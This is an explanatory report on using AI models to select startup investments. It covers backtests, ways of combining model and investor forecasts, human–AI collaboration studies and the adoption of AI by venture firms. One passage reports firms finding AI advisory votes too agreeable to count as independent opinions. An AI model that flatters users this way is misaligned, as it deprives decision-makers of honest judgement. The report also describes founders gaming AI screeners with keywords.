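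The researchers report that the system matched the VCs' precision, but the VCs had invested in only 6 of the 259 startups, and 2 of those succeeded. One more success among the 6 would have raised their precision from 33% to 50%. On the 130 startups that the researchers hadn't used to tune the system, its ranking scored 0.24 on a measure that roughly averages precision over every possible cut-off, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking.

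The most recent test has a more encouraging result but a bigger problem with hindsight. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, to score companies that the British fund Sapphire Capital Partners had backed. Two of the paper's authors work at the fund. The model read each company's original pitch document, along with web pages and official records, and gave it marks in six categories, such as founders and market. A program combined the marks and capped those that no outside source supported. The model then reviewed its marks and could only lower them.

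The researchers focused on 142 investments that were at least three years old, because the fund hadn't yet written off any of its newest ones.

| What ranked the 142 investments | Rank correlation with the multiple |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna with the cap and the review | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna alone | 0.38 |
| Formula using sector, stage and size of first investment | 0.27 |
| Size of the fund's first investment | 0.03 |

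If the fund invested more in the startups it believed in most, its judgement was almost unrelated to the results. But the size of a first investment also depends on how much the company needs, so the last row is a weak test of that judgement. Many of the multiples are the fund's estimates for shares it still holds.

A correlation of 0.45 within a group that investors had already chosen would be remarkable, since most other methods have struggled there. Hindsight may explain part of it, because GPT-6 Luna's training data runs to May 2026, after most of the outcomes, and the web searches returned pages from any date. Companies that had more than doubled in value had outside support for 64% of the categories the researchers checked, compared with 38% for those the fund had written off. Early progress would produce that difference, but so would the press coverage that follows success. Tang and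 Carson acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

A fund could avoid the problem by recording a model's score for each new pitch on the day it arrives, alongside the partners' own scores. Ihlamur and colleagues propose something similar for Product Hunt, with new launches scored every week. Their results would take 18 months, and measuring returns on shares would take most of a decade. By then the fund would be using a different model.

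## Do investors do better when they use a model?

A fund that records a model's scores alongside its partners' scores must also decide how to combine them, which it can do in four main ways.

| Method | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The investor and the model score each startup separately, and the average decides | A weak forecaster drags down a strong one |
| Screening | The model shortens the list, and the investor chooses from what is left | Nobody looks at the startups the model drops |
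| Overruling | The model's verdict stands unless the investor objects | The investor objects too often |
| Supplying inputs | The investor grades each startup on set criteria, and the model weighs the grades | Bias in the grades passes into the score |

### Averaging two forecasts

Averaging two forecasts helps when their errors differ. In this invented example, an angel investor and a model forecast the third-year revenue of four startups, in thousands of pounds.

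| Startup | True revenue | Angel's forecast | Model's forecast | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| C | 800 | 600 | 700 | 650 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Average error | | 150 | 150 | 100 |

For A and B, one forecast is too high and the other too low, so averaging them partly cancels the errors. For C and D, both forecasts err in the same direction, so averaging doesn't help.

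If the angel's typical error is σ₁, the model's is σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

½ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If an angel investor and a model each have a typical error of 100, and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 71. If the investor's typical error is 200 and the model's is still 100, the average has a typical error of 112, and the investor would do better to use the model alone. The more correlated the errors are, the closer in skill the investor and the model must be for the average to beat the better forecast alone.

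| Correlation of errors, ρ | The average beats the better forecaster only if the weaker one's typical error is less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times as large |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times as large |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times as large |

A weighted average of the two forecasts can be more accurate than the model alone. In the example where the errors are independent and typically 200 for the angel and 100 for the model, giving the model 80% of the weight and the angel 20% cuts the typical error to 89. But the investor then has to know how accurate each forecaster is, and few investors have enough finished deals to work that out.

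Giving the model and the manager equal weight worked well in business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five situations and found that a combination of the two beat either one alone every time. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in results that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. This implies that the better one alone had an R² of about 0.56. Nobody forecasts startups nearly that well, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

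Doctors and AI systems also seem to make different mistakes, so combining their judgments can help. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone. An angel investor who has met the founders and a model that has learned from thousands of companies might complement each other in the same way. The little evidence from ventures is less encouraging. In the Kickstarter test, averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a worse forecast than the model alone.

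### Letting the model shorten the list

Suppose 20 of 1,000 startups will succeed, and an investor has time to study 100 of them and fund 10. The table shows how many successes the investor should expect among the 10.

| How the investor chooses the 100 | Successes among the 100 | Successes among the 10, if the investor then picks at random | Successes among the 10, if the investor doubles the success rate |
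|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| With a model that triples the success rate | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The 1.2 figure assumes that the investor is as good at sorting the model's shortlist as at sorting a random group. That is optimistic if the investor and the model rely on the same clues, because nearly every startup on the shortlist will have them. Reference calls and meetings are more promising because they provide information the model didn't have.

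The model also rejects 14 of the 20 successes, any of which could have been the fund's one big winner. A fund could estimate this loss by following a random sample of the startups its model rejected, though it would have to wait years for the results.

### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

The broadest evidence on people who receive AI advice comes from work other than investing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in units of standard deviation to compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 more recent papers on generative AI, which includes language models.

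| How people with AI did, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

AI agents did almost all the searching and reading for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The second row uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. Even so, two almost separate sets of studies showed the same pattern.

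In the 2024 analysis, whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. One group of researchers used the same design for three tasks, and two of them show this contrast. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

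In most comparisons, models have chosen startups as well as or better than investors. An investor who takes advice from a good model should therefore expect to choose better than they would alone, but not better than the model. That may be enough, because a model can't negotiate a price or persuade a founder to accept the money. For an investor who has to be involved anyway, the useful comparison is between investing with the model's advice and investing without it.

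*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases and never told them whether they had been right. In the few experiments that gave this feedback, people working with an AI did 0.12 better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the rest they did 0.17 worse, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations of the AI's advice seemed to help only people who got feedback. Without feedback, people given explanations did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone, perhaps because a fluent explanation is convincing whether or not the advice is good.

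None of those experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. If feedback is the cause, startup investors are at a disadvantage, because their feedback is late and noisy, which Berger and colleagues warn obstructs learning. A fund could speed up feedback by having partners judge old pitches alongside the model and showing them each result immediately.

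The form of the advice may matter too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher working with an AI model than alone, and they gained even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, as a score on a dashboard does, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

### Overruling the model

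Researchers disagree about whether people improve a model's forecasts by adjusting them. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from three unadjusted models with those of four prominent economic forecasters who adjusted their models' output. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. Comparisons of the same model with and without adjustments also showed that adjusting helped more often than not, with some significant exceptions. But *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) cites five studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people often made a model's forecasts worse.

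Economists have two advantages that may explain their success. They can know about something the model has no data on, such as a new tax, which is like Meehl's broken leg. They also find out within months whether an adjustment helped. An angel may also know things the model doesn't, but can't find out as quickly whether an adjustment helped. The American and French studies of VCs' investments suggest that this slower feedback matters, because the startups VCs funded despite a low model ranking did worse than the others.

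### Algorithm aversion

Some investors never use a model. When people prefer a human forecaster to a model that forecasts better, psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people use a model's forecasts. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a model make them, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. The model's forecasts were much better, correlating 0.53 with the students' results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

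People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Yet of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both the model's results and their own (or another person's), 83% saw the model do better. Seeing a person make larger mistakes didn't put participants off that person as much.

Most of a startup model's picks fail, so following one would take patience. If 16% succeed, a partner who follows the model will usually see several failures before the first success. The partner's own picks may fail even more often, but these experiments suggest the partner will forgive those failures more readily than the model's.

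People are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Dietvorst and colleagues later asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' results on a mathematics test, using either their own forecasts or those of a model that was wrong by an average of 17.5 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. The adjustments averaged less than five points. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model. In another of their experiments, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

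A VC firm could copy this by letting partners move a startup's score slightly. But a 10-point limit would be too small if a partner discovered that a founder had falsified sales figures, so the firm would also need to let partners veto a startup based on specific facts they can document.

Algorithm aversion isn't universal. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, and they didn't systematically favour the answers that came from humans. This doesn't necessarily contradict evidence of aversion among people staking money on a forecaster, since that is a different task.

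The evidence on VCs is thin. For *How Algorithms Can Diversify the Startup Pool*, Hernandez, Raveendhran and colleagues (2019) interviewed seven VCs at six small and midsize firms. The VCs thought people were better than algorithms at judging how founders get along, and one recalled founders who barked at each other and forgot the investor was in the room. A Darden School of Business summary concludes that many VCs have algorithm aversion, but seven interviews can't show how common it is. Preferring a meeting to a model's score is also a mistake only if the score forecasts better. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier research that found experts resisted models' advice more than laypeople did, so long careers may make VCs harder to persuade.

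### People grade, the model weighs

Investors could keep their meetings and let a model make the final calculation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest scoring impressions such as a founder's commitment and feeding the scores to the model, which would also give investors the sense of control that reduces their aversion to models. The firm Venture Science works in roughly this way. Its analysts agree on the criteria and their weights, then each scores every criterion independently, which shows where they disagree.

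The best support for this division of labour comes from older research, in which formulas made better use of doctors' observations than the doctors did. The evidence on AI is positive but weak. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis also links dividing the work to better results, though the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways.

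The partners' biases would still affect the grades, but a fund that records the grades can eventually check which ones predict returns and change their weights. It can't do this with unrecorded impressions.

### How VC firms use AI

Most firms use AI to find and check deals and leave the decision to people. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026) between May and December 2025, mostly in Europe and North America. All of them worked at or with VC firms that make substantial use of AI, so ordinary firms probably use less.

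| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding startups | Watches company registers, job adverts, web traffic and product launches | Set the filters |
| Screening | Scores and ranks startups | Study those above a threshold |
| Due diligence | Searches documents, compares revenue with similar companies, marks unusual contract clauses | Interpret the findings and meet the founders |
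| Decision | Criticises the investment memo | Vote |
| After investing | Tracks results and suggests people to hire | Advise founders and make introductions |

One firm's system processes about 1,000 startups a week and forwards a few dozen. Another firm estimated that its partners look directly at only the top 5% to 7% of teams. A model described as an assistant can therefore make most of the rejections.

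Several firms that had tried giving AI an advisory vote found its answers hard to interpret and too agreeable or fragile to count as an independent opinion. Firms also keep people in charge because pension funds and other backers expect partners to answer for their choices. That is a good reason for a person to sign the decision, but it isn't evidence that the person forecasts better than a model.

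Hellmann and colleagues expect human conviction, gut feeling and personal networks to become firms' main advantages as AI spreads. They argue that AI can't have gut feelings because it isn't sentient. But investors need more accurate forecasts, and a model may produce those without feeling anything. Their argument about networks is stronger, because founders choose investors partly for the introductions they can make.

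### Firms that let a model decide

Two of the firms interviewed went further. In one, the investment committee consists of two partners and a model, and the partners consider a deal only if the model approves. The other firm has no committee and invests automatically when several models agree. It never leads a funding round, so it doesn't have to negotiate, and it invests only on terms it set in advance.

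The automatic firm also avoids judging founders. It treats the track record of the startup's earlier investors as a sign of the founders' quality. Its models therefore depend on other people's judgement, and this approach would stop working if every investor used it. Hellmann and colleagues don't name the firms or report either firm's returns, so the interviews can't show whether giving a model this much power improves returns.

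Firms' own accounts tend to describe speed and reach. Hernandez and colleagues report that Social Capital used an online system that could make a funding decision within hours from a startup's transaction data. Women owned 42% of the startups it selected, and more than half of the founders weren't white. Those figures suggest the system reached founders whom VCs often overlook, but they don't measure how the companies performed. To show that a model makes money, a fund would need to compare its audited returns after fees with those of funds that started in the same year. It would also need enough finished investments that one lucky winner couldn't explain the result.

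### When many investors use similar models

A model may lose some of its advantage as rivals adopt it. When Bissoto retrained his models on successive five-year periods, their lead over random selection and a simpler formula grew until about 2016, then levelled off or shrank, though it didn't disappear. He takes this as a sign that some investors had begun to exploit the same patterns.

A simpler explanation is that many startups funded after 2016 had not had time to go public by 2020, when Bissoto's data end. He checked this by training the models on rounds from 2016 to 2018 and testing them on rounds from 2019 and 2020. Their forecasts of which startups would go public improved for Series A to C and worsened for later rounds. If competition were the cause, the advantage should have shrunk in the early rounds too, since he finds the largest gains there.

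Competition between investors with similar models is more likely to raise startup prices than to make forecasts less accurate. Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of being worth €50 million and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is €10 million. If only one investor notices it and buys shares at a valuation of €4 million, the expected multiple is 2.5. If five investors with similar models bid the valuation up to €9 million, the expected multiple is 1.1. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second most of the expected profit goes to the founders.

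Firms told Hellmann and colleagues that many of them subscribe to the same databases, so the same startups appear on their lists at about the same time, and finding one early now gives only a brief advantage. Some firms respond by moving faster. Others collect data that rivals can't buy, or get to know founders before their startups appear in the databases. Well-known firms still have the advantage of their reputation.

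Similar models also make similar mistakes. If five investors each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good startup, and they judge independently, all five will reject it about 3% of the time. If they all follow the same model, the founder will get the same answer from each, so all five will reject the startup 50% of the time.

Founders are adjusting as well. Interviewees described startups that rewrite their websites and profiles to include the words they think AI systems look for. Some VCs see this as a sign of resourcefulness, while others have added checks. A useful clue can stop working when weak startups copy it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 startups are strong, and a certain phrase appears on the websites of 60% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. Of the 150 startups that use it, 40% are strong. If copying raises the share of weak startups using the phrase to half, 510 startups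 use it and only 12% of them are strong, compared with 10% of the whole group. A model trained on older websites would still give startups higher scores for using it.

Clues that are expensive to fake, such as tax records or confirmed sales, should last longer than wording.
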